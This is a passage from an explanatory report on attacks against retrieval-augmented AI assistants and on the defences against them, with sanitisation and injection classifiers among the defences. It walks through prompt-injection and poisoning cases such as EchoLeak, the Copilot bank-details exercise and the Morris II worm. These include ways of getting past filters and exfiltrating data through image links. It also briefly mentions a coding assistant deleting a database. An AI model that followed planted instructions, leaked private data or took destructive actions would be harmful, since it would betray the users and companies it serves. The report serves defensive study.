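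RAGCrawler, an attack by Yao and colleagues, sends the model ordinary questions without ever instructing it to repeat anything, and records the answers as a graph of linked facts. It then looks for gaps in the graph, such as a software fault with no recorded fix, and sends questions about those. With 1,000 questions, it reached an average of 66.8 per cent of 1,000 documents across four collections and four models.

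An attacker reaches a document when the system retrieves it to write an answer, but this does not necessarily give the attacker the document's text. When Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on their five systems, it reached between 38 and 84 per cent of the documents but recovered the wording of at most 1 per cent. The attacker gets paraphrased facts, which may be enough for someone who wants to learn a company's plans but are less useful to someone who wants to republish a licensed handbook.

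Yao and colleagues tested the value of the stolen answers by building a substitute assistant from them. It answered between 38 and 53 per cent of the test questions and declined the rest, so it was a poor replacement for the original, but it was cheap to make. The attacker's own model cost about 50 cents or less per collection, and the researchers quote a price of $20 per 1,000 requests for a commercial search service.

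These percentages depend heavily on how a team sets up its experiment. Both teams tested RAGThief on 1,000 documents from the same Covid collection, with the same type of model and search software and the same number of passages per query. RAGThief reached 13 per cent of the documents in Yao and colleagues' test and 86 per cent in Coşğun and colleagues'. The teams used different versions of the attack code, which may explain much of the gap. Setups differed even more in earlier studies. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists one study whose system fetched two passages per query and another whose system fetched twenty. It is therefore safer to conclude that a persistent attacker can take most of a small, unprotected collection than to rely on any one percentage.

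### Why probing looks like ordinary use

Attacks that demand the retrieved text are fairly easy to spot. Naseh and colleagues asked GPT-4o to separate natural queries from attempts to probe the system. It flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the queries from three older extraction attacks, but only 1.2 per cent of the yes-or-no questions from their own attack. Models may also refuse such demands. In Yao and colleagues' tests, RAGThief got nothing from GPT-4o mini, while RAGCrawler's ordinary questions still reached 47 to 80 per cent of the documents.

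The assistant is meant to answer questions about details in stored documents. An employee who wants to know the notice period in a contract and an attacker checking whether the database holds that contract may type the same sentence. They differ in what they do with the answer, which the software can't observe.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether two detectors could tell attack questions from ordinary ones. On the Covid collection, GPT-4 flagged 5.8 per cent of the attack questions and 7.6 per cent of the ordinary ones, so a flagged question was no more likely than any other to be an attack. The other detector, Mirabel, flags questions that are unusually close to a single stored document. On the scientific papers, it flagged 99 per cent of the attack questions and 88 per cent of the ordinary ones. Its developers had reported fewer false alarms on general trivia, but people who consult a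 specialist collection often ask about one particular document.

Extraction should be easier to detect from a user's whole history than from single questions. An intent detector flagged only 1.07 per cent of RAGCrawler's questions, and Yao and colleagues argue that the malicious pattern exists only in the sequence. They propose tracking how queries relate to one another but did not test this. A thousand questions from one account would stand out in many companies if someone counted them, but five questions about one document would look like a short conversation.

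Naseh and colleagues explain why the signal is hard to remove. To hide which documents it holds, a system would have to either answer worse when it has a document, which would defeat the purpose of the database, or answer equally well without it, in which case the model wouldn't need a database.

### Databases without a login

An attacker who can connect directly to a vector database does not need to question the assistant. The index holds text as well as vectors, so the attacker can simply read the documents. UpGuard, a security company, warns that owners can set up Chroma, an open-source vector database, without any check on who connects or what they may do. If such a server is on the internet, anonymous visitors can read and change its data, which would also let them plant content.

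Counts of exposed retrieval databases are rough. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites TrendAI Research's count of 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. Some of these servers may still require a password or have held only test data, so the number of real document collections open to anyone could be much lower. UpGuard considers exposed Chroma databases far less common than exposed databases of older types, but growing in number.

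In November 2024, Trend Micro searched for servers running four programs that developers use to build RAG systems, including the vector databases Chroma and Weaviate. It found 80 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, and 57 of them (71 per cent) had no apparent authentication. Owners of vector databases may be more careful, since their servers hold documents.

Developers could usually have secured an exposed database, since every major vector database supports authentication, according to Orca Security's *vector database security risks*. Orca blames a habit of experimenting first, in which developers set up a temporary trial system and then keep using it. A company could therefore spend months testing what its assistant reveals while an old copy of the same index sits open on a forgotten server.

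### How much carries over to real assistants

The evidence on membership inference and extraction comes from systems that researchers built themselves, mostly from public documents. For ethical reasons, Coşğun et al. and Nguyen et al. chose not to attack commercial products. Their results show that the methods work on the basic design, but not how often they would succeed against a product with usage limits and staff who watch for misuse.

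Database size matters most for extraction. A system that fetches ten passages per query can return at most 10,000 passages in 1,000 queries. That is ten times the size of the test collections, so an attacker can retrieve most of one even if many passages come up repeatedly. In a collection of a million passages, it is at most 1 per cent. Yao and colleagues argue that their attack suits large collections because the attacker's cost per question doesn't grow with the database. But a larger database takes more questions to cover, and each one costs money and risks discovery.

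Membership inference is less sensitive to size, since the attacker needs the search to find only one document and can describe it precisely. Near-copies are a greater difficulty in large office collections. A shared drive may hold six versions of the same contract, and an attacker would then learn that something very like the document was there, but not which version. Naseh and colleagues removed near-copies of the absent documents before testing. The attacker also needs some documents known to be absent to set the cut-off, which the researchers already had.

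In most of the test systems, the researchers ran small open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A commercial model may refuse more often to repeat its documents, but it may also answer questions about them more accurately, which would strengthen the membership signal. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the largest of the four models gave the attacker the clearest signal on all three collections, and the smallest gave the weakest.

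None of these experiments gave different users different permissions, so the attacker's account could search everything. That is realistic for a public help assistant, where every customer searches the same articles. It is much less realistic for a company assistant that checks what each employee may read, because an attack could reach only the documents that the account being used is allowed to read.

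The share of a database recovered can also be a poor measure of harm. *Pirates of the RAG* acknowledges that its results count public and private text alike, and that a real attacker may want something specific. An attacker who extracted 90 per cent of a help centre's articles might get nothing that wasn't already on the website. An employee who wanted to know about planned redundancies could ask about them directly, and a few dozen questions might find most of what the assistant could retrieve on the subject, however large the database was.

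## How are the two combined, and has it happened outside research?

An attacker who knows which sources an assistant searches can plant text in one of them and wait for the assistant to fetch it. Researchers have used this method to make Microsoft 365 Copilot present false bank details as genuine, and to show that it could leak private company data. There is much less evidence that criminals do the same.

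### From a planted email to a leaked file

Suppose an outsider wants to read the company's confidential redundancy plan. The company assistant can search the plan, but the outsider has no account. The attack could go like this:

1. The outsider learns that the assistant indexes incoming email, perhaps from the vendor's documentation.
2. The outsider emails an employee a message about staffing that also contains instructions for the model. The assistant's software indexes the message that night.
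3. Nothing happens for days or weeks. Then the employee asks the assistant about staffing, and the software retrieves the message.
4. The message enters the prompt along with genuine documents. If the model follows the instructions, it puts details of the plan in its answer.
5. The details leave the company, for instance in the web address of an image that the chat window loads automatically.

The assistant searches with the employee's permissions, so the attack can reach anything the employee can open. The outsider doesn't need to know the plan's file name, because an instruction can describe the kind of information wanted and leave the search to the model.

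The first stage is easy when the target is a widely sold product, because an attacker can get a copy and study it. What the attacker learns then applies to other customers with the same settings. A system that a company has built for itself takes more work to study, but prompt injection can help. In June 2025, Zenity's researchers attacked a customer service agent that they had modelled on McKinsey's. They looked for an email inbox that an agent managed, then used injected prompts to learn the agent's knowledge sources and tools. With that information, they wrote a prompt that made the agent fetch private customer data from its retrieval database and email it out. Microsoft, whose Copilot Studio software ran the agent, quickly fixed the issue, though MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

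The last stage depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster may need only a convincing answer, because the employee who reads it then makes the payment. A data thief needs a way to get the data out, and developers have closed some routes. OpenAI, for example, stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses out of private data. In September 2025 the security company Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character. ChatGPT then opened the addresses in the order that spelled out the data.

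### The two conditions for RAG poisoning

A planted text has to rank high enough for the software to retrieve it, and it then has to change what the model writes or does. If $r$ is the chance of retrieval and $g$ is the chance that a retrieved text has the intended effect, the attack succeeds with probability

$$r \times g$$

If the software retrieves an injected text for 80 per cent of the relevant questions ($r$), and the text works half the time it is retrieved ($g$), the attack succeeds on 40 per cent of those questions. Tests such as AgentDojo put the injection straight into material the agent reads, so they measure $g$ but not $r$.

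In the earlier example about parental leave, the system retrieved the official policy, with a similarity of 0.8, and a manager's email, with 0.6. A planted text with a similarity of 0.9 would rank first and displace the email. Two such texts would displace the policy as well, and the model would receive only the attacker's version.

An attacker can make a text more similar to an expected question by writing that question into it, which requires no access to the index. But a text that closely matches one question is less likely to be retrieved for others. Matching one question is enough for an attacker who wants to change a single payment, but one who will take any confidential data needs a text that matches everyday questions. The software also splits long documents, so the matching words and the harmful part have to be close enough together to stay in the same piece.

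To meet the second condition, the text can contain a false statement or an instruction. An injection filter will not detect a false statement, such as a wrong notice period, because it contains no instruction. But the model may also receive a genuine passage with the correct period and rely on that instead. An instruction can avoid this problem by telling the model to disregard the other passages.

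Zou and colleagues set out these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an influential early study. They built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. In the simplest version, the first part was the target question and the second was a short passage, written by a language model, that supported a wrong answer. When they planted five texts per question in collections of millions of texts, the systems gave the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time.

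The result showed that a huge collection gives little protection, since only the passages nearest the question reach the model. But the attacker knew the question in advance, and the standard test system fetched five passages, so the five planted texts could be all it fetched. An attacker would find it harder to predict the question or to supply every passage in an office where many documents discuss the same supplier and employees word their questions differently.

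Later work supports some of this caution. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang and colleagues compared 13 poisoning methods and found that they worked well on the standard question-and-answer collections but much worse on expanded versions. More elaborate systems, including agents that use retrieval, were still vulnerable.

### Bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot

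Three cases show the chain in practice. MITRE labels all of them exercises, meaning that researchers ran them, and reports no victims.

| | Copilot bank details | Morris II | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Zenity | Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi | Aim Labs |
| When it became public | August 2024 | March 2024 | June 2025 |
| Target | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email assistant with a retrieval database | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
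| Aim | Divert a payment | Leak personal data and spread | Leak company data |
| Known victims | None | None | None |

Zenity first found that Copilot indexed every email an inbox received, even if the recipient never opened it. The researchers then questioned Copilot and learned which markers separated the parts of the prompt and what the search function was called. They refined their text by trial and error on a separate copy of the product.

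The finished email contained a question and answer about a supplier's bank details, with the attacker's account in place of the supplier's. It also contained instructions for the model, which the researchers hid from the recipient. Copilot's software added the email to the retrieval database. The email had no effect until the user asked for the supplier's details to make a payment.

The software then retrieved the email. Because the researchers had copied Copilot's own markers, the model treated the false details as an extract from a real document. The instructions made it ignore its other search results and attach a reference in the usual format, so the user saw an ordinary answer.

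Zou and colleagues had planted five texts to outnumber the genuine documents, but Zenity needed only one email because its instructions told the model to disregard the others. MITRE gives no success rate, so the exercise shows that the attack could work but not how reliably.

The exercise stopped before any money moved. Zenity Labs' account describes a hypothetical victim who unknowingly pays the attacker. MITRE likewise says financial harm would follow if a victim made the transfer. Microsoft said it was investigating and continuing to improve its protections.

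### The Morris II email worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi created one that consists of text and named it after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. It targeted an assistant that stored incoming emails and retrieved past correspondence to write replies.

The researchers first tested prompts on the public model that powered the assistant. They then sent the assistant an email containing a prompt designed to make the model copy that prompt into its output and include personal data. The assistant drafted a reply and stored the email in its retrieval database.

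Later, the assistant retrieved the stored email while writing to someone else. The model followed the instructions, so the new reply contained a copy of the prompt and data such as email addresses and phone numbers. If the recipient used a similar assistant, that assistant would store the reply, and the process could start again, all without anyone having to click on anything.

Whether such a worm would spread depends on how many new assistants each infected one reaches. Suppose an assistant writes 50 replies, retrieves the prompt for 10 per cent of them, and copies it half the time, and that 20 per cent of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant. The average number of new infections is then

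$$50 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.5$$

and the worm dies out. If 60 per cent of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant, the average is 1.5 and the worm grows. The experiment showed that each step was possible, but it could not establish these numbers for the world's email. They would also be lower wherever people check drafts before sending them.

In 2025, Radware showed a similar route in ChatGPT. An agent with access to a mailbox could collect the owner's contacts and send them the malicious prompt. This was more realistic because people were already connecting their mailboxes to ChatGPT, but it was also a demonstration by researchers.

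### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found it in January 2025. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a separate safeguard at each stage.

The attack began with an email to an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to detect instructions aimed at Copilot, but the researchers worded their instructions as an ordinary business request to the human reader, and the classifier did not block the email. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email in any answer.

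When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software retrieved the email together with internal material. The model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive details that the employee had access to, and wrote them into a web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed links written in one particular format.

A link would have sent the data only if the employee clicked it. The researchers therefore made Copilot present the address as an image, which the chat window tried to load automatically. Another safeguard blocked images from sites that Microsoft had not approved, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The request went through Teams to the researchers' server, carrying the data.

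MITRE lists no discovery step for EchoLeak. Zenity had already publicised how Copilot handled incoming email, and the researchers could rely on the model to find the sensitive material. An attacker who targets a well-known product may therefore need to do very little to discover its retrieval database beforehand.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. How much that shows depends on how well Microsoft could search its own records, because victims would have seen at most a broken image and had little to report.

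Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from a production AI system. That is too broad if demonstrations count, since Rehberger had extracted a ChatGPT conversation in 2023 and MITRE lists later demonstrations against Google Bard and Slack's AI assistant. If only real thefts count, EchoLeak doesn't qualify. Unlike the other attacks, EchoLeak didn't require the victim to click a link or ask about the attacker's document.

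### Attacks by real adversaries

MITRE also records incidents, which are attacks by someone other than a researcher testing a system. In two of them, the attacker wrote text to steer an AI system, and both attempts apparently failed.

The first was Skynet, malware that the security company Check Point reported in June 2025. Its author had included a message telling any AI tool that examined the code to report the code as harmless. The message did not work on the models Check Point tested. The malware looked unfinished, since it gathered files but did not send them anywhere.

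The second came a month later and could have done much more damage. Someone used an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. The code was meant to start an agent and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly distributed it in an official release on 17 July 2025 and had withdrawn that release by 25 July. According to Amazon, a syntax error stopped the code from running, and no customers were affected. The attacker tampered with the software itself rather than relying on a model to retrieve a stranger's document.

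Consistent with this record, MITRE graded direct injection as Realized in July 2026, but indirect injection and the retrieval entries only as Demonstrated. Skynet's message looks like an indirect injection by a real attacker, but it failed, and MITRE may require a successful attack for the Realized grade. The grades may have changed since. The ATT&CK entry that MITRE added in October doesn't show whether it now considers indirect injection Realized, because real cases of direct injection alone could have justified the entry.

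Other criminals have successfully attacked AI services without planting instructions for a model. In September 2025, someone published a fake connector that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker added ordinary code that secretly copied every email to their own address. A group called Storm-2139 used stolen accounts and carefully worded prompts to make Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service produce sexual images of celebrities, which MITRE classes as a jailbreak.

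The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved AI. According to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), the attackers used one engineer's hacked computer and a compromised internal AI tool to reach two other engineers' wallets. Binance also described fake recruitment interviews and malicious downloads, but not prompt injection. This account is evidence that attackers value companies' AI tools, but it does not show whether they gave a model hidden instructions.

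One exercise came close to being a real attack. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on containing an injected prompt for ClawdBot, a personal AI agent now called OpenClaw. Within eight hours, 16 people had downloaded and run it, and their agents had followed the prompt and contacted O'Reilly's server. O'Reilly only warned them of the danger. A criminal could have taken over their computers the same way, so the lack of confirmed thefts doesn't mean ordinary users are hard to reach.

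### Planted instructions on the public web

Incident records depend on someone noticing an attack, but researchers can also search for the planted text itself. In 2026, Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known prompt injection patterns. SecurityWeek reports that they used the model Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

Google found that much of the suspicious text came from research papers, educational blog posts and articles about prompt injection, so a count based only on matching phrases would mostly measure how much people write about the subject.

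Some of the remaining cases were pranks by website owners, and others were meant to keep AI agents away, raise the site's ranking or give agents helpful guidance. A smaller share was malicious. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, a few pages had instructions to send out data, in one case the computer's password file and login keys. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using that research at scale.

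*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also concludes that text meant to interfere with AI systems is already on the web, and describes it as a growing source of tension between automated systems and the sites they read. This fits Google's finding that some site owners plant instructions to keep agents away, a motive largely unrelated to theft.

These findings are good evidence that people outside research plant instructions for models. They are weaker evidence that the instructions work, since an archive can contain a page whose instructions no agent has followed. Google's search could also miss attacks with unfamiliar wording, and Google left social media for a later study. Most importantly for retrieval databases, a public web archive contains no private email, and the Copilot, Morris II and EchoLeak attacks all began with an email.

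### Why are there so few recorded incidents?

In earlier editions of its ranking, OWASP relied on practitioners' votes. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the vote counted for 75 per cent of the 2026 ranking and data from 6,639 incidents for the other 25. OWASP took the incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.

The two sources differed sharply on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it kept first place overall but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to stop injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the incident count understates the risk.

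There are at least two other possible explanations. Victims may not notice or report attacks, or few skilled attackers may be trying. The number of recorded incidents depends on all of these things:

$$\text{recorded} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share filed as prompt injection}$$

The invented figures below show how each explanation could produce the same count.

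| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Filed as prompt injection | Successful attacks | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Few skilled attackers | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| Under-reporting | 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 10,000 | 10 |

The record would show ten incidents in every row, but the last row would have a hundred times as many successful attacks as the others.

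OWASP's explanation has some support. Newer models resist injection much better than older ones, and EchoLeak had to get past several Microsoft safeguards. But strong defences can't easily account for the whole gap. Persistent attackers still succeed against good models in tests, and many companies surely have weaker protection than Microsoft. If large numbers of skilled attackers were trying, more should have succeeded. The explanation is also hard to disprove from incident counts alone, because a low count can always be attributed to good defences.

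Attacks may be under-reported for several reasons. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products, so an attack on an assistant that a company built for itself may never appear in one. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would see almost no sign of it. A company that did notice might report a data leak without knowing that an injected prompt had caused it. Before November 2024, someone reporting a flaw could not classify it as prompt injection under CWE.

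OWASP's 2026 report on AI agents supports the same conclusion. It links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's separate list of risks for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The apparent conflict with the incident data may arise because a database entry can record the result of an attack, such as leaked data, while OWASP's mapping shows where injection could play a part.

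The incidents in that article are weaker evidence than its headline suggests, because none of them, as the article describes them, required anyone to inject a prompt. The Postmark thief used ordinary code. In the attack on LiteLLM, a popular component of AI agents, an automated attacker stole the token needed to publish updates and released two versions with a hidden back door. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a database with no attacker involved.

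The main evidence that such attacks are really rare is Google's scan, which found few serious attempts in places where anyone could have planted them. Attackers also have other methods they know work, such as the fake job interviews in the Binance theft. An injected email takes little effort to send, but a thief who needs quick results may prefer to deceive a person. The main gap in this argument is email, which Google's scan didn't cover.

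The evidence fits a mixture of few skilled attackers and poor records better than it fits strong defences alone. Microsoft and Google could settle much of the question, because they run both the mailboxes and the assistants that read them. If they published how many planted instructions their filters block each month, and how many they later find got through, researchers could start replacing the table's invented figures with real ones.

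## What can input sanitisation stop?

Programmers can prevent SQL injection almost completely, but nobody has found an equivalent fix for prompt injection. Input sanitisation, which removes, alters, marks or blocks suspicious content before a model acts on it, can only make attacks less likely to work. The best methods cut the success rate of known attacks about tenfold, but most of the defences that researchers tested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

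### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's surname and looks it up in a database. If the program pastes the surname into the text of the database command, a visitor can type something that the database runs as an extra command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database a command with a gap in it and sending the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it searches for whatever the visitor typed as a surname, even if the visitor typed a command.

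*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent of this gap. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it could take a stranger's text as an instruction wherever a developer puts it.

SQL has a strict grammar, so a program can identify exactly which characters form a command. Natural language is harder to filter because the same sentence can be a command or a piece of information, depending on who is reading it and why. If the leave policy tells staff to send a form to the personnel department, that sentence is information for an employee who asked about the rules, but a step to carry out for an agent whose user wants the form sent. A filter that looks only at the words can't distinguish the two cases.

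David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection fully and should plan for the remaining risk. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products whose sellers claim to "stop" the attack. By this argument, sanitisation can't give the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. The argument doesn't establish how much sanitisation can lower the attack's success rate, which depends on the method.

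### Cleaning the text

Input sanitisation removes text that a person would not see. It usually runs once per document, when the software indexes it, but an application can also clean tool results and users' messages as they arrive. The software deletes hidden parts of a page, strips out invisible characters and replaces unusual versions of letters with standard ones. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Good sanitisation software would delete that instruction before the model received the CV.

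Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested input sanitisation on 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. They hid injections in several ways, including in image descriptions and accessibility labels, which help blind people use a page. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the injection.

| Where the injection was | No defence | Hidden markup removed | Characters normalised | All defences |
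|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning works on the hiding place it was designed for and does almost nothing elsewhere, so a company needs both. The last column overstates the effect of cleaning because it also includes a rule that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence it writes. Averaging the better of the two cleaning results in each row gives about 10 per cent, a fairer estimate for cleaning alone.

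Cleaning reduced the system's performance only slightly. With both kinds of cleaning, the share of questions it answered fell by about two percentage points. Removing markup added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalising characters added five.

Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49 per cent used visible instructions in the body of the page. Sanitisation leaves such text alone because a reader can see it and may need it. Another 31 per cent used odd characters inside blocks of computer code, which the software preserved. In the remaining 20 per cent, the user's question happened to resemble the attacker's task.

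Invisible characters matter most for agents that can run code. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models quiz questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint that anything was hidden, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1 per cent of the time. With a tool for running code, the rate was at most 11 per cent. When the prompt also explained the encoding, the most susceptible models could write a program to decode the instruction, and they followed it 98 to 100 per cent of the time. An outsider who controls only a document would usually face the conditions that produced the lower rates.

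Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Several Indian scripts use these characters to join letters correctly, and some emoji need them to combine several symbols into one picture. Graves therefore recommends removing only the particular patterns that attackers use to encode messages. Deleting all of the characters would corrupt the documents of a company with staff in India, for example, even though the attack rarely works against a plain assistant.

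### Marking untrusted text

Marking comes later, when the application assembles the prompt. It leaves the untrusted text in place but labels it as data. Microsoft researchers introduced the best-known version, spotlighting, in 2024. In the simplest form of spotlighting, the application puts delimiters around the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Stronger forms change the text itself, for example by putting a special symbol between all the words or encoding the whole passage, so that the model can recognise untrusted text at every point.

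*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reports that spotlighting reduced attack success from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent in early tests by the technique's developers. Spotlighting marks text without deleting any of it and needs no extra model.

It still depends on the model treating the marked text as data. An attacker who learns the delimiter can also write a false one, as Zenity's researchers did with Copilot's markers. An application can make this harder by choosing a random delimiter for each prompt, but an attacker may not need to escape from the marked text. A persuasive message can present the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's request, and the model may then carry it out even though the instruction comes from text marked as data.

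### Classifiers that flag injections

A classifier scores how closely a text resembles an injection, and the application blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The classifier can run on documents before indexing, on retrieved passages and tool results, or on what the user types. Most classifiers are small, fast models, and a company can add one without changing its main model.

The simplest kind of filter looks for suspicious words, and it both misses attacks and flags harmless requests. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested one for comparison. The filter caught only 3.5 per cent of attacks but flagged 22.9 per cent of harmless requests on security-related subjects, because people who write about injection use the same words as people who attempt it.

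Trained classifiers do better, but their results depend heavily on the text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen of them on material that AI agents read. In one banking task with no attacker, a tool confirmed that it had updated a password, and the classifier PIGuard gave this message the highest possible injection score. An agent using PIGuard would have failed the task.

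The table shows five of the classifiers. The first column of figures gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each classifier would have stopped at its normal threshold. For the other columns, Liu set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts, and measured the share of injected texts it caught. τ-bench simulates customer service agents, and BIPIA puts injections in emails, tables and programming advice.

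| Classifier | Harmless tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

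PIGuard looks excellent on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu traced the difference to its training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. Horizon-Labs was trained on the kinds of text that agents read, and it led on both agent benchmarks although its training data included no material from either. A high score on a public benchmark may only mean that the benchmark resembles the training data, so a company should test a classifier on its own emails and documents.

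False alarms add up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks involved about 3.5 tool results each, and ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 30.1 per cent of results. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one per task would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.301)^{3.5} \approx 0.71$$

which is close to the 69.1 per cent that Liu measured. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an agent that reads 50 results in a long task would have about a 40 per cent chance of being stopped for no reason.

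Other evaluations mostly agree that older classifiers either miss many attacks or flag many harmless texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI v2 caught only 8 per cent of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 4.2 per cent, while a classifier from the company Deepset caught 99.8 per cent of attacks but also flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless texts. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, none of its methods caught more than 12.5 per cent of attacks in a mixture of benchmarks, too few to justify automatic blocking. Horizon-Labs shows that a classifier can do much better on familiar kinds of text, though it still missed most of the BIPIA attacks.

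A developer can instead ask a general language model to judge each text, but the wording of the question matters. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the judge caught between 11 and 93 per cent of indirect injections across four versions of the question. The version that caught 93 per cent also flagged 91 per cent of the harmless emails from BIPIA, which made it unusable for filtering an inbox.

### How a good filter can produce mostly false alarms

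Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 1 | 989,901 |

The filter flags 10,098 documents, and the chance that a flagged document is malicious is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

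or about 1 per cent. If a member of staff checked each one for a minute, the work would take 168 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. If the company deleted them all without checking, it would lose about 1 per cent of its harmless documents to remove 99 bad ones. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, or one harmless document in 10,000.

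Shire and Kim found the same effect with a real classifier. It scored very well on ordinary test data, and about 89 per cent of its flags were correct when one text in ten was an attack. When they recalculated for one attack in a thousand texts, only 7 per cent were correct. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that because nearly all traffic is harmless, developers should not treat missed attacks and false alarms as equally serious when they set a threshold.

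A second filter would help less than it would if its errors were independent, because filters tend to misclassify the same texts. With independent errors and the same accuracy as the first, it would pass on 98 of the malicious documents and only 100 of the harmless ones. Shire and Kim's best classifier blocked about a third of the harmless security-related requests they had taken from public collections, usually with high confidence. A simpler classifier in the same study gave a high injection score to a request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt. Several filters could all wrongly flag a company's own security handbook.

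Retraining helped less than one would expect from the averages. Shire and Kim added to the training data 419 harmless examples that sounded like attacks. False alarms fell from 48 per cent to 0.1 per cent on similar specially written examples, but stayed at 31 per cent on requests from the public collections.

A more promising arrangement uses a check that takes little computing power to decide which texts need one that takes more. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers the main model computes while processing a text. When 1 per cent of tool results contained attacks, the probe and a second check together stopped a median of 95 per cent of otherwise successful attacks, in applications that appeared in the training data. A standard probe stopped 79 per cent with about the same number of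 checks. Both figures are upper limits because they depend on the assumption that the second check never misses an attack.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on where the filter runs. During indexing, the company can hold back a flagged document until someone has reviewed it. At retrieval, the filter has only a few passages to check, but an employee is waiting and may get an answer that leaves out the official policy.

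### Removing instructions from retrieved text

Some newer tools delete the suspicious part of a text and let the rest through, so a false alarm does much less harm. They usually run after retrieval or a tool call, just before the text enters the prompt. In the earlier penguin example, such a tool would ideally remove the request for a joke and keep the newsletter's information about family leave.

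CommandSans, the tool that Das and colleagues built, looks for any instruction addressed to an AI system, malicious or not. A small model marks each token that belongs to such an instruction, and the software deletes the marked tokens. An instruction to a human reader, such as a request to post a form, should stay. Das and colleagues chose a model too simple to follow instructions, so that an attacker could not give it orders.

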